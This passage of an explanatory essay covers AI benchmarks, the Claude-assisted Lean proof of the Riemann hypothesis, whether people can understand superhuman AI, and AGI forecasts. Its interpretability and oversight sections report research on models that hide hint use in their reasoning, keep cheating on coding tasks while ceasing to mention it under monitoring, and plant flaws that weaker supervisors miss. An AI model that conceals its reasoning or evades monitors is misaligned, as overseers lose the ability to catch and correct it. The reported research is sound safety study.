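The pass mark matters too. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, complains that METR's best-known chart requires only 50 per cent success, and that nobody has figures for 95 or 99 per cent. An employee who failed at half their tasks would need a lot of supervision. Second Thoughts also notes that by 2018 language models were beating people at a reading-comprehension test but were still useless for most tasks.

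### Superhuman results on problems with checkable answers

The clearest rise in scores came on FrontierMath, a set of original mathematics problems from Epoch AI whose answers a computer can check. Its hardest level, Tier 4, began in July 2025 with 50 research-level problems, and the best model scored about 5 per cent. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and then solved the only problem that no AI had yet solved, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, meaning it can no longer distinguish between the strongest models.

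The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected version, with 43 problems in Tier 4, after it found errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems. But the errors can't explain most of the rise. Even if 42 per cent of the original Tier 4 problems had wrong answers, and the best model of 2025 had solved all of those correctly, its true score would have been only 47 per cent.

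Solving open problems is stronger evidence that AI has surpassed people than solving FrontierMath problems, whose answers someone already knew. The newsletter Understanding AI lists several such results from 2026. An OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in May, and OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September and 706 significant results in October. A mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

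AI can also complete long programming projects if it can check its own progress. In Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, an agent must write its own version of a program without seeing the original code. It can see what the original produces from any input, so it can keep comparing the two programs' outputs until they match. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that agents can do this, and his headline describes the tasks as a week long.

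Even when a task has a clear score, AI models can make less progress than people for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours, worth roughly $2,500, for each further 1 per cent improvement. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a record from March 2026. At METR's rate, people would have gained about 4 per cent for that money. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, while two older models made no real progress.

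METR's estimate of the human cost is very uncertain, and stronger models have come out since. Still, the models had an exact goal, so vague instructions can't explain their small gains. The contest's maintainer thought that about 70 per cent of the models' ideas were usable in principle, but many were not very original.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

AI companies have published some of the best data on how AI performs on work that people needed done. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported how often coding agents succeeded at tasks that the company's researchers had given them, with an AI classifier judging the outcomes. Over the previous six months, people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

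OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), counts only the tasks that agents completed without help:

| Human time the task would need | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates also varied with the kind of work, from 79 per cent at monitoring training runs to 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. Code is usually easier to test than most office work, so the 25 per cent figure doesn't fit a simple division between checkable and uncheckable tasks. Part of the difficulty may be that new code for such a system has to fit a lot of existing software. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain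 mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

An agent can be valuable even if it often fails. If a researcher can spot a failed attempt in five minutes, she loses little by letting an agent try first. In separate questions, OpenAI asked researchers how much of their team's computing power and how much of its staff they would give up to keep their agents for three months. The median answers were 30 per cent of the computing power and 40 per cent of the staff.

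### Naam's comparison with the forecasts

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam used these OpenAI reports and a similar Google chart, which covers a single period, to estimate time horizons on real research tasks. At 80 per cent success, the horizon was about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools.

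Forecasters often estimate a model's horizon from its score on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Naam found that this method gave figures 41 times too high for Google and 33 times too high for OpenAI, which works out at about six hours and nine hours. The forecast in the original *AI 2027* scenario was more than 100 times too high. He also says that OpenAI's real horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario or the index would imply.

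The success rates in OpenAI's November report allow a rough check. Treat the two groups as tasks of three and six hours, and fit METR's curve of success against task length to each month's results. Its steepness, β, falls from about 1 in March to 0.66 in October, and the horizons are:

| Success rate required | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 141 minutes | 2.6 times |
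| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3 times |

The October figure at 80 per cent is close to Naam's, and it did grow slowly, but the 50 per cent horizon on real tasks doubled about every five months. By Naam's rule of thumb, the benchmark horizon doubles with every five points gained on the index. OpenAI's models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), so the benchmark horizon should double about every 3.7 months. Horizons on real tasks are therefore falling behind the benchmark, slowly at 50 per cent success and quickly at 80 per cent.

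The 80 per cent figure is sensitive to small changes in the results, because success was far below 80 per cent in both groups of tasks and the curve has to be extrapolated from hours down to minutes. If agents had succeeded at 30 per cent of the longer tasks in October, instead of 35, the same calculation would give an 80 per cent horizon of 38 minutes, more than double the current figure, even though the agents had done worse. OpenAI's September chart divides tasks into several groups, and results for short tasks would make the estimate steadier.

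The hours may not be comparable either. METR times a generally skilled programmer, and Naam acknowledges that an expert in the field might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, that could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Researchers may also have given agents different kinds of tasks over time, a problem OpenAI raised, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). If they assigned harder work as the agents improved, the success rates understate the improvement. OpenAI also changed its method between the two reports, so its figures for January to July can't simply be combined with the later ones.

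Hanania's *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think* cites the main chart from Naam's article against a critic who had pointed to exponential trends on METR's and Epoch AI's measures. Naam is right that people should not read those trends as forecasts of AI's performance on real work. His figures of 33 and 41 times are much less reliable, because they depend on the success rate he chose and on whose hours he counted.

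### From more work to better results

AI systems may complete a project and still produce work of little value. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published by Kirgis and colleagues in July 2026, describes two case studies in which Claude Opus 4.8 agents worked on unpublished research questions from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. Another run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that the agents struggled with research judgement, not programming.

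The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found a similar gap between activity and results in software output. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. At the top of that range, coding activity per release roughly doubled (2.8 / 1.3). Some of the extra work may have improved the products. But people still have to decide what to build and whether it is ready, and users have limited time for new software.

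### A lasting limit or a delay

One explanation for the gap is that skill in mathematics and code doesn't carry over well to other kinds of work. Understanding AI suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, which requires working out what the couple want but haven't said. Researchers have tried to measure this ability by letting AI organise live events and manage a real café and a shop, where it has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. In 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026), Rob Wiblin lists the gap between AI's performance on clean and messy work as one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting AGI.

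The other explanation is that messy work is simply harder, and AI will reach it later. Benjamin Todd, who founded 80,000 Hours, argues this way. He says in *The most important graph in AI* that people can break a project of several years, such as a doctoral thesis, into pieces of a few weeks or months, which AI could then do with a little oversight. This would work well for some projects, but in others, such as a thesis whose question changes after the first year, choosing the pieces is a large part of the work.

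OpenAI had been giving its models open problems in mathematics for more than a year when the breakthroughs started. They came after it moved to a model with a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Log-perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, believes the gap in AI research could close just as suddenly, perhaps as soon as 2027, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026).

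Zvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, accepts that such a jump is possible. He thinks lower perplexity may not have caused the jump in mathematics, since everything else about the models was improving too. Ideas in AI research are also harder to check than proofs. OpenAI's own researchers still think they are better than AI at choosing which ideas to pursue, but one told the company that he or she wasn't at all sure this would last.

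The gap's trend over time could settle the matter, though its size can't. If the gap held steady at 33-fold, or about five doublings, performance on real tasks would reach the forecast level about a year and a half late at OpenAI's recent pace on the index. If the gap kept widening, that would point to a lasting limit, or at least a much longer delay.

To measure the trend in ordinary work, an AI company could keep a private collection of real assignments, including vague ones, and give the same collection to every new model. The people who set the assignments would judge the results without knowing whether a colleague or an AI had produced them. If the 80 per cent horizon on this collection doubled every four months or so, the gap between benchmarks and ordinary work would be a delay. If it hardly moved for another year or two while benchmark scores kept rising, the case for a lasting limit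 would be much stronger.

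## Whether people could understand such systems

People can usefully grade an AI's work only if they can tell good work from bad. That becomes harder as AI improves, and some writers expect that people will not be able to understand superhuman AI at all.

A person may fail to understand what an AI system has produced, why the system produced it, or what it will do next. Suppose an AI system draws up a national railway timetable. The planners may find the timetable too complicated to follow, or they may read it easily but not know why every fourth train stops at one small town. Even if they learn the reason, they may be unable to predict what the system will do when snow closes a line. Vinge's argument was only about this third problem, prediction.

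Checking a result is different from understanding it. Anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051 without knowing how somebody found the two factors. A person can also understand a proof without being sure it is correct. The mathematician Peter Scholze wasn't entirely sure of a proof he had written himself, so he publicly backed a project to check it in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step (Quanta Magazine, 2021).

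### The Riemann proof

Bernhard Riemann proposed the Riemann hypothesis in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, whose inputs are complex numbers (numbers with a real part and an imaginary part). The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that at all the other zeros, the real part of the input is exactly ½.

It matters because these zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. According to *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* (Datta, 2026), there are 78,498 primes below a million, and a method that goes back to Gauss estimates 78,627. That estimate is 129 too high. If the hypothesis is true, the error for primes up to x must stay below √x × ln x / (8π), however large x becomes. At a million, this limit is about 550.

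On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude. The argument also covers Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. He had started in earnest on 6 October and made the main breakthrough on 15 November. Alpöge chose the general approach, but he wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". He released 17,374,215 lines of Lean code in 175,187 files rather than a conventional paper, according to HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026).

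### How people checked it

A small program called the kernel does Lean's checking. It accepts a step only if the step follows from the axioms or from earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* points out that this is an older and much more literal kind of software than a language model, so nobody has to take Claude's word for anything. But a proof can pass the kernel and still mislead people, and the checkers tested for that too:

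| What could have gone wrong | What the checkers did |
|---|---|
| A step doesn't follow | Compiled all 175,187 files and ran each through a proof checker |
| The code proves an easier statement | Used two separate tools to compare the theorem with the definition in Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library |
| A hidden assumption does the work | Listed the axioms behind the five main theorems and found only Lean's three standard ones |
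| The checking program has a bug | Ran the complete proof through checkers that other people had written independently |
| Malicious code fools the checker | Exported the proof as inert data before checking it |

The comparison with Mathlib mattered because a computer can't tell whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intend. People have to check that by reading the statement, and this one is short. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) also shows that Mathlib's version existed before the proof, so Alpöge and Claude couldn't choose wording to suit their proof.

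Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a log of his checks of the proof. One independent checker, nanoda, accepted it in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, accepted it in just over three. Five files initially hit a third checker's step limit but passed when he raised it. Con-leche comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint (2026).

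On 21 November the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib declared "full confidence" in the result. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that a few extra runs were still going the next day, including one that used Lean's own kernel on the complete export. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors, according to Techno-Science (2026). The proof could be wrong only if several separately written checkers all failed on it or number theorists misread a short definition. Few long proofs by people have had such strong support.

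### What mathematicians can explain so far

The figure of 250,000 pages, which many reports gave for the length of the proof in ordinary language, was a joke. Alpöge said so on 23 November, according to WIRED Japan's *AIが数学界屈指の難問「リーマン予想」を証明*, and later apologised for it. The Week's *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* still repeated the figure as fact in December.

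At ten seconds a line, reading the code would take about 48,000 hours, or 27 working years. But much of it was padding, and Alpöge himself said that it contained a lot of obvious rubbish. Datta reports that a team soon compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original. Someone could read that in six weeks at the same speed, though they could read a line of Lean without understanding why it is there.

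Explanations have started to appear. On 2 December Olga Holtz, a mathematician at Berkeley, published a six-page note, described in MeteoWeb's *L'ipotesi di Riemann spiegata agli esseri umani* (2026). She takes a weighted sum over certain primes and samples it only at fourth powers (1, 16, 81, 256 and so on), giving the sample at j⁴ a weight of 4j³. She proves that the Riemann hypothesis is true if the total for j up to T grows no faster than T^(2+ε) for every positive ε. A single zero in the wrong place would make the total swing above this limit. Since T² is the square root of T⁴, the largest point sampled, this is again a square-root limit on an error.

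Holtz doesn't prove the hardest part, that the total stays below the limit. For now, the full argument for this exists only in Lean. The argument uses a chain of theta lifts, a technique for turning one highly symmetrical function into another. In a note that Zvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge credits Claude with suggesting the chain's length, √x lifts for primes up to x.

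A simplified calculation shows why that length works. The proof estimates one quantity from above and from below, and the largest terms cancel. What is left limits R, the error in counting primes. With a chain of m lifts, R counts m times over, but the cost of the argument grows with m². Suppose, leaving out constants, that

m × R ≤ x + m², so R ≤ x/m + m

The right-hand side is smallest when m = √x, which gives R ≤ 2√x. A shorter chain gains too little, and a longer one loses too much. A person can therefore understand why Claude's suggestion was good, even though Alpöge had not thought of it.

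Such fragments don't yet amount to an understanding of the proof. In November the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*). Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, said that "we've learned almost nothing mathematically" from it and compared the method to strip-mining (The New Indian Express, *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*). In September, Tao and 24 other Fields medallists had written that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for reaching conceptual understanding (The Straits Times, *Top maths prize winners warn AI race is threat to field*).

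Little evidence so far suggests that the proof contains ideas people couldn't grasp. The number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that it basically contains all the number theory of the past 50 years. Probably no one person knows all of that, but specialists collectively do. Tao had expected a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between fields. Zador writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, no new type of mathematics was necessary. He isn't a mathematician, and he generated his map of the proof automatically, so this assessment could change. If it holds, the proof is hard to understand because of its length and breadth, which more readers and more time can overcome. Abhishek Saha, a mathematician in London, told WIRED that his colleagues could write the proof up in under 10,000 pages and perhaps under 1,000. The classification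 of finite simple groups, which people produced over decades, takes more than 10,000.

### The prize and the rival proof

The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis but hasn't decided whether to pay. On 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules "were drawn up in a pre-AI era", according to IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The rules don't specify whether mathematicians can "accept" a proof they have checked but not understood.

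Hours after Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo appeared online. Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, had worked for almost 12 years without AI on a version of the hypothesis that covers an even wider family of functions. His former supervisor at Stanford, Brian Conrad, had been reading the draft for months, and they had planned another year of work. According to Rzeczpospolita's *Pracował nad dowodem niemal 12 lat i planował jeszcze rok*, Conrad told The Washington Post that if they said nothing, people would come to believe that human creativity needs AI.

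Masullo's draft is not yet a proof. About eight hours after posting it, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. On page 522, Masullo had left himself a note to state and prove the main theorems about where the zeros lie. According to Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, Conrad called the draft credible and without major gaps, but Masullo said it was "in no way" fit for submission.

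Nobody can fully explain Alpöge's proof, although everyone can be confident that it works. Conrad thought it "completely outrageous" to release a proof that its author didn't fully understand. His objection makes sense if a mathematician's job is to explain. But if the aim is only to know whether the hypothesis is true, Alpöge's proof is more useful than Masullo's work, because Masullo can explain what he is trying to do but nobody knows whether it works.

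### Proofs that nobody can survey

Mathematicians have argued about this since 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-colour theorem. Under the theorem, any flat map can be coloured with four colours so that no two neighbouring regions match. They showed that any smallest counterexample would have to contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of regions. A computer then spent over a thousand hours confirming that no smallest counterexample could contain any of them, a check that no person could repeat by hand.

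The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979) that accepting the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem changed what "proof" means. He thought a proof should be surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can read it through and be convinced by it. Nobody could survey the computer's part, so belief in the theorem relied on evidence that the machine had worked properly, the kind of evidence a physicist has for an experiment.

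Tymoczko imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, whose early proofs are brilliant and easy enough for people to follow. Later, Simon says that some proofs are too long to give but that he has verified them himself. Because he has been right so often, mathematicians begin to accept "Simon says" as a reason to believe a theorem. Tymoczko thought an appeal to a computer had the same form, although people have better grounds for trusting computers. Another philosopher, Paul Teller, replied in 1980 that surveying is a way to check a proof, not part of what makes it a proof.

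The Riemann case makes Simon less hypothetical, since Claude supplied some of the central ideas and not only the routine cases. But mathematicians didn't have to take Claude's word for the result, because they relied on checkers short enough for people to read and test. Georges Gonthier had used formal checking for the four-colour theorem by 2005, completing a formal proof that included the part done by computer. Formal checking resolves most of Tymoczko's worry about trust, but it doesn't make a proof easier to learn from.

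### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Chess offers some evidence on whether people can learn from a system that is far better than they are. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, first released in 2023, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues set out to find ideas that Google DeepMind's AlphaZero used and people didn't, and then to teach them to people.

Inside AlphaZero's network, each chess position corresponds to a long list of numbers, z. The researchers compared positions from lines of play that AlphaZero preferred with positions from lines it rejected. They looked for a second list of numbers, v, that consistently gave the preferred line at least as high a score:

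v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(rejected)

Each such v is a candidate concept, a bit like "keep the king safe" but without a name. The researchers trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on examples of each candidate and kept the candidate only if that version got better at new examples. They also discarded candidates that matched patterns in human games too closely.

Four grandmasters each tried to solve positions that illustrated some of the remaining concepts, then saw the moves AlphaZero would have played, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions. Nobody explained the concepts in words, so the grandmasters had to work them out from the moves, as people do when they study a champion's games.

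The study is encouraging, but four players are too few to show how a larger group would do. There was no comparison group of grandmasters practising on unrelated puzzles, so it's hard to say how much of the gain came from getting used to the task. The players chose AlphaZero's moves more often in selected positions, which doesn't show that they would win more games. The most important limitation is that the researchers deliberately selected concepts that another program could learn from examples. The result therefore shows that people can learn some of AlphaZero's concepts, but gives very little indication of how many.

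### Whether some truths are closed to people

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn gave a reason to expect limits on human understanding. He called a mind "cognitively closed" to a theory if its ways of forming concepts can never lead it to understand that theory. A monkey, for example, can never understand what an electron is. Human minds also evolved, so McGinn expected that there were things they could not understand either, and he thought the link between brain and consciousness was one of them. If he was right, an AI system that formed concepts differently might understand things that people never could.

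The physicist David Deutsch argues in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can in principle understand anything that can be explained. He compares people to universal computers. Once a computer can run any program, another computer can be faster or have more memory, but it can't compute a different class of things. Deutsch thinks people reached a similar threshold when they became able to create explanations. Other minds might be faster or remember more, but he thinks people can make up the difference with tools. He considers the belief that some explanations will always be beyond people to be much like belief in the supernatural.

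Deutsch's comparison with computers doesn't fully support his conclusion, because a person can run a program without understanding what it does. Someone with unlimited paper and patience could carry out every step of the Lean check by hand and learn no number theory. McGinn's comparison with monkeys also has a weakness, because people, unlike monkeys, can write down what puzzles them, divide the problem among specialists or ask for a simpler explanation. McGinn could answer that these methods only help with concepts that people are able to form. Nobody can settle the matter by producing an example of a truth closed to human understanding, since anyone who could explain it would show that it wasn't closed. The Riemann proof and the chess study give Deutsch modest support, as people have so far been able to learn at least part of what AI found.

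Even if Deutsch is right, people may not have enough time in practice. If a specialist needed six months to absorb each of the 706 mathematical results that OpenAI released in October, absorbing them all would take 353 years of work. Mathematicians could understand any result they chose, but not all of them, and AI could produce the next batch before they had finished. The problem is worse when a decision has a deadline, because a manager who has to decide by Friday cannot use an explanation that takes a year to follow.

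AI can shorten the work by writing the explanations. MeteoWeb reports, for example, that ChatGPT helped write Holtz's note. This is safe in mathematics because other people can check the explanation against the proof. But when an AI system explains its own decision, the reader needs some other way to tell whether the explanation is true.

### Reading a model's reasons

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to find out how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic replaced parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku with a more readable approximation and traced which components affected the output. When they asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, they found a component for Texas that led to the answer, Austin. When they swapped in the component for California, the model answered Sacramento. This is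 strong evidence that the Texas component helped produce the original answer, because replacing it changed the answer in the way they predicted.

The researchers also asked the model to add 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed the last digit. When they asked how it got 95, the model described the method taught in school, carrying the 1. It had presumably learned this description from people's explanations, and it did not match how the model had actually computed the sum.

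The method gave satisfying results for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to analyse. Claude 3.5 Haiku was also a small model by the standards of 2026. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), Lu, Gallagher and colleagues took a less detailed approach. They found a single measure, in three openly available models, of how closely a model was keeping to its usual role as a helpful assistant. Limiting how far a model could drift from that role made harmful replies less common. A measure like this can help people predict problems, but it does not explain any particular answer.

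Reading the reasoning a model writes while it works is far easier. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested how honest this reasoning is by giving models the same questions with and without a hint. In cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39 per cent.

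Baker and colleagues at OpenAI got a more hopeful result the same year. They used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the other model's reasoning, and 60 per cent when it could see only the actions. But when they trained the monitored model not to express an intention to cheat, it kept cheating and stopped writing about it.

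These findings are compatible, because a model can use a hint without writing anything down, but a complicated way of cheating is hard to plan without notes. Written reasoning can therefore be good evidence of a problem, but reasoning that reveals no problem is only weak evidence that there is none, especially if the developer has trained the model to make its reasoning look good. This weakness matters for any law that requires officials to give reasons, since an AI system could supply a plausible reason that played no part in the decision. The exact percentages in these findings come from models that are now old.

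### Weaker judges of stronger models

If people can't follow a system's work, they might still judge it with the help of another system. Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models argued for different answers to a question about a story, and a judge who couldn't read the story chose between the answers. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time after a debate, against 60 per cent without one. For weaker AI models acting as judges, the figures were 76 and 48 per cent.

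Part of the benefit probably came from letting the debaters quote the story, because the judges could see which quotations were genuine and so had some firm facts to start from. In many real disputes, nobody can supply such facts. People may then be as easily misled as they were in Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments, although nobody in those experiments argued against the AI system.

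Judges also do worse as the gap in ability widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues tested this in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025) with games in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, using Elo ratings to measure the gap. At a gap of 400 points, they estimated that the supervisor would succeed 52 per cent of the time in a debate, 14 per cent in a game of deception and 10 per cent at spotting a flaw that the stronger model had planted in code. These games only roughly resemble office work, but the differences in success rates suggest that a method that works for one kind of supervision may fail badly at another.

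### Why advice is harder to check than a proof

Suppose an AI system advises a supermarket chain to close 40 shops. The directors can't check this advice the way mathematicians checked the Riemann proof. The mathematicians had agreed on an exact statement before the proof existed, but the directors may disagree about whether they want higher profits next year or a stronger business in ten years, and about how much the staff should matter. The code also contained everything the proof needed, whereas the advice depends on facts about rents, customers and competitors, some of which may be wrong or missing.

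A program could check whether the advice follows from its stated assumptions. That check would be useful but limited, because the assumptions could still be false. If the advice needs 12 independent assumptions and each is 95 per cent likely to be true, there is only a 54 per cent chance that all of them are. No program can confirm that the list is complete. It might omit, for example, the assumption that no rival will open next door to the shops that remain.

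Unlike a weather forecast, an AI system's advice to close some of a chain's shops can't be checked by waiting for the outcome. If profits rise after the closures, they might have risen anyway, and the chain will never know what would have happened if it had kept the shops open. Someone who knew the trade better than the AI system could judge its reasoning directly, but the example assumes that no such person exists.

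The chain can still learn something by closing four shops first and comparing them with similar ones that stay open, or by recording how often the system's forecasts come true. These methods work best when decisions are small, frequent and easy to reverse. A government that has to decide on a Sunday night whether to rescue a failing bank gets one attempt, and has to act before anyone can find out whether the advice was good.

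## How far the forecasts can be trusted

Nobody can test the arrival of superhuman AI on a small scale, so governments and companies that want to prepare for it have to rely on forecasts. Forecasters have four main ways to estimate the date: they extend a trend, model its causes, ask experts, or look at what bettors and investors expect.

### Extending a trend

The best-known trend is in METR's time horizons. Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), with colleagues at METR, put the 50 per cent horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at around 50 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In March 2026, METR evaluated an early version of Claude Mythos Preview and put its horizon at at least 16 hours.

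Suppose the trend continues until AI can do a month's work, or 167 hours in a working year of 2,000. Going from 16 hours to 167 takes log₂(167/16), or about 3.4 doublings. In January 2026 METR gave three doubling times, which depend on how far back the data go:

| Data since | Doubling time | Month-long tasks at 50% success | Month-long tasks at 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 89 days | January 2027 | July 2027 |
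| 2023 | 131 days | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| 2019 | 196 days | January 2028 | February 2029 |

The last column uses the earlier example's assumption that the 80 per cent horizon is a quarter of the 50 per cent horizon, so the 80 per cent horizon needs two more doublings to reach the same length.

The choice of row is a matter of judgement, and the 2024 row suits someone who thinks the methods of the past few years have permanently raised the pace. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on the same data, predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) takes up a sizeable share of spending on computing power. A company that raises this share from 2 to 20 per cent gets ten times as much reinforcement learning for the same total spending, but once the share reaches 50 per cent, it can at most double.

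The assumed doubling time can move a forecast by years. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) assumed that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 170 days, and forecast that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80 per cent reliability in 2029. The shortest doubling time in the table gives July 2027.

METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the tasks it was using in May 2026. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks used for the original horizon estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. METR needs some tasks that a model fails in order to estimate its horizon, and the strongest models were failing too few. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, but Lee points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. That interval covers 3.7 doublings, which is more than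 the number of doublings between 16 hours and 167. *How to game the METR plot* counted only 14 tasks in the range that mattered for the models it discussed, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon a lot.

The trend also depends on which tasks are used to measure it. When METR (2026) introduced a new set in January, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent. The estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. In the example above, this moves the forecast date for month-long tasks more than two months earlier, although the models were the same.

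The estimated doubling time still seems more reliable than the estimated horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large equals 1.2 doublings and would shift the dates in the table by three and a half to eight months. The reanalysis could not rule out that METR had timed stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time itself. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, also objects that METR timed a very small and unrepresentative group of people.

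METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50 and 80 per cent trends look alike. That similarity is weaker evidence than it seems because, as METR (2026) acknowledges, the two figures come from the same two-parameter curve and so aren't fully independent.

METR's 20 November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But when models had to design new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of the tests useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The trend on checkable tasks is therefore a poor guide to when AI could choose its own research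 projects.

### Modelling the causes

Extending a trend assumes that whatever drove it will continue. A causal model is an attempt to describe what drives progress, including AI's own contribution to research, so it can predict that the trend will speed up or slow down.

AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast*, which accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario in April 2025, used two models. One extrapolated the trend in METR's time horizons. The other estimated when AI would reach top scores on a research engineering test, then added time for each difference between the test and real work. The forecasters combined the results with their own judgement about matters such as geopolitics.

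The blogger titotal criticised these models that summer in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), partly because some runs of the horizon model assumed that each doubling would take 10 per cent less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes five months, infinitely many fit inside 50 months (5 / 0.1), whatever horizon AI starts from. Starting at one hour, AI reaches month-long tasks after 27 months. Starting at 3.6 seconds, a thousandth as long, it gets there after 42 months, only 15 months later. With steady five-month doublings, the gap would be more than four years. The forecasts from these runs therefore depended mostly on the assumed curve and surprisingly little on the evidence about current AI.

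Lifland corrected the model, and the corrections were part of why he moved his own forecast later. He also replied that the models, with median dates of 2029 and 2030, still gave a roughly 25 to 40 per cent chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027. The project challenged its critics to produce a better forecast. That is fair, but even the best available model can be too weak to support a date.

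The project replaced these models in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) says the project's overall forecasts rely partly on modelling and partly on intuition, but that a model helps people combine more considerations than they could in their heads.

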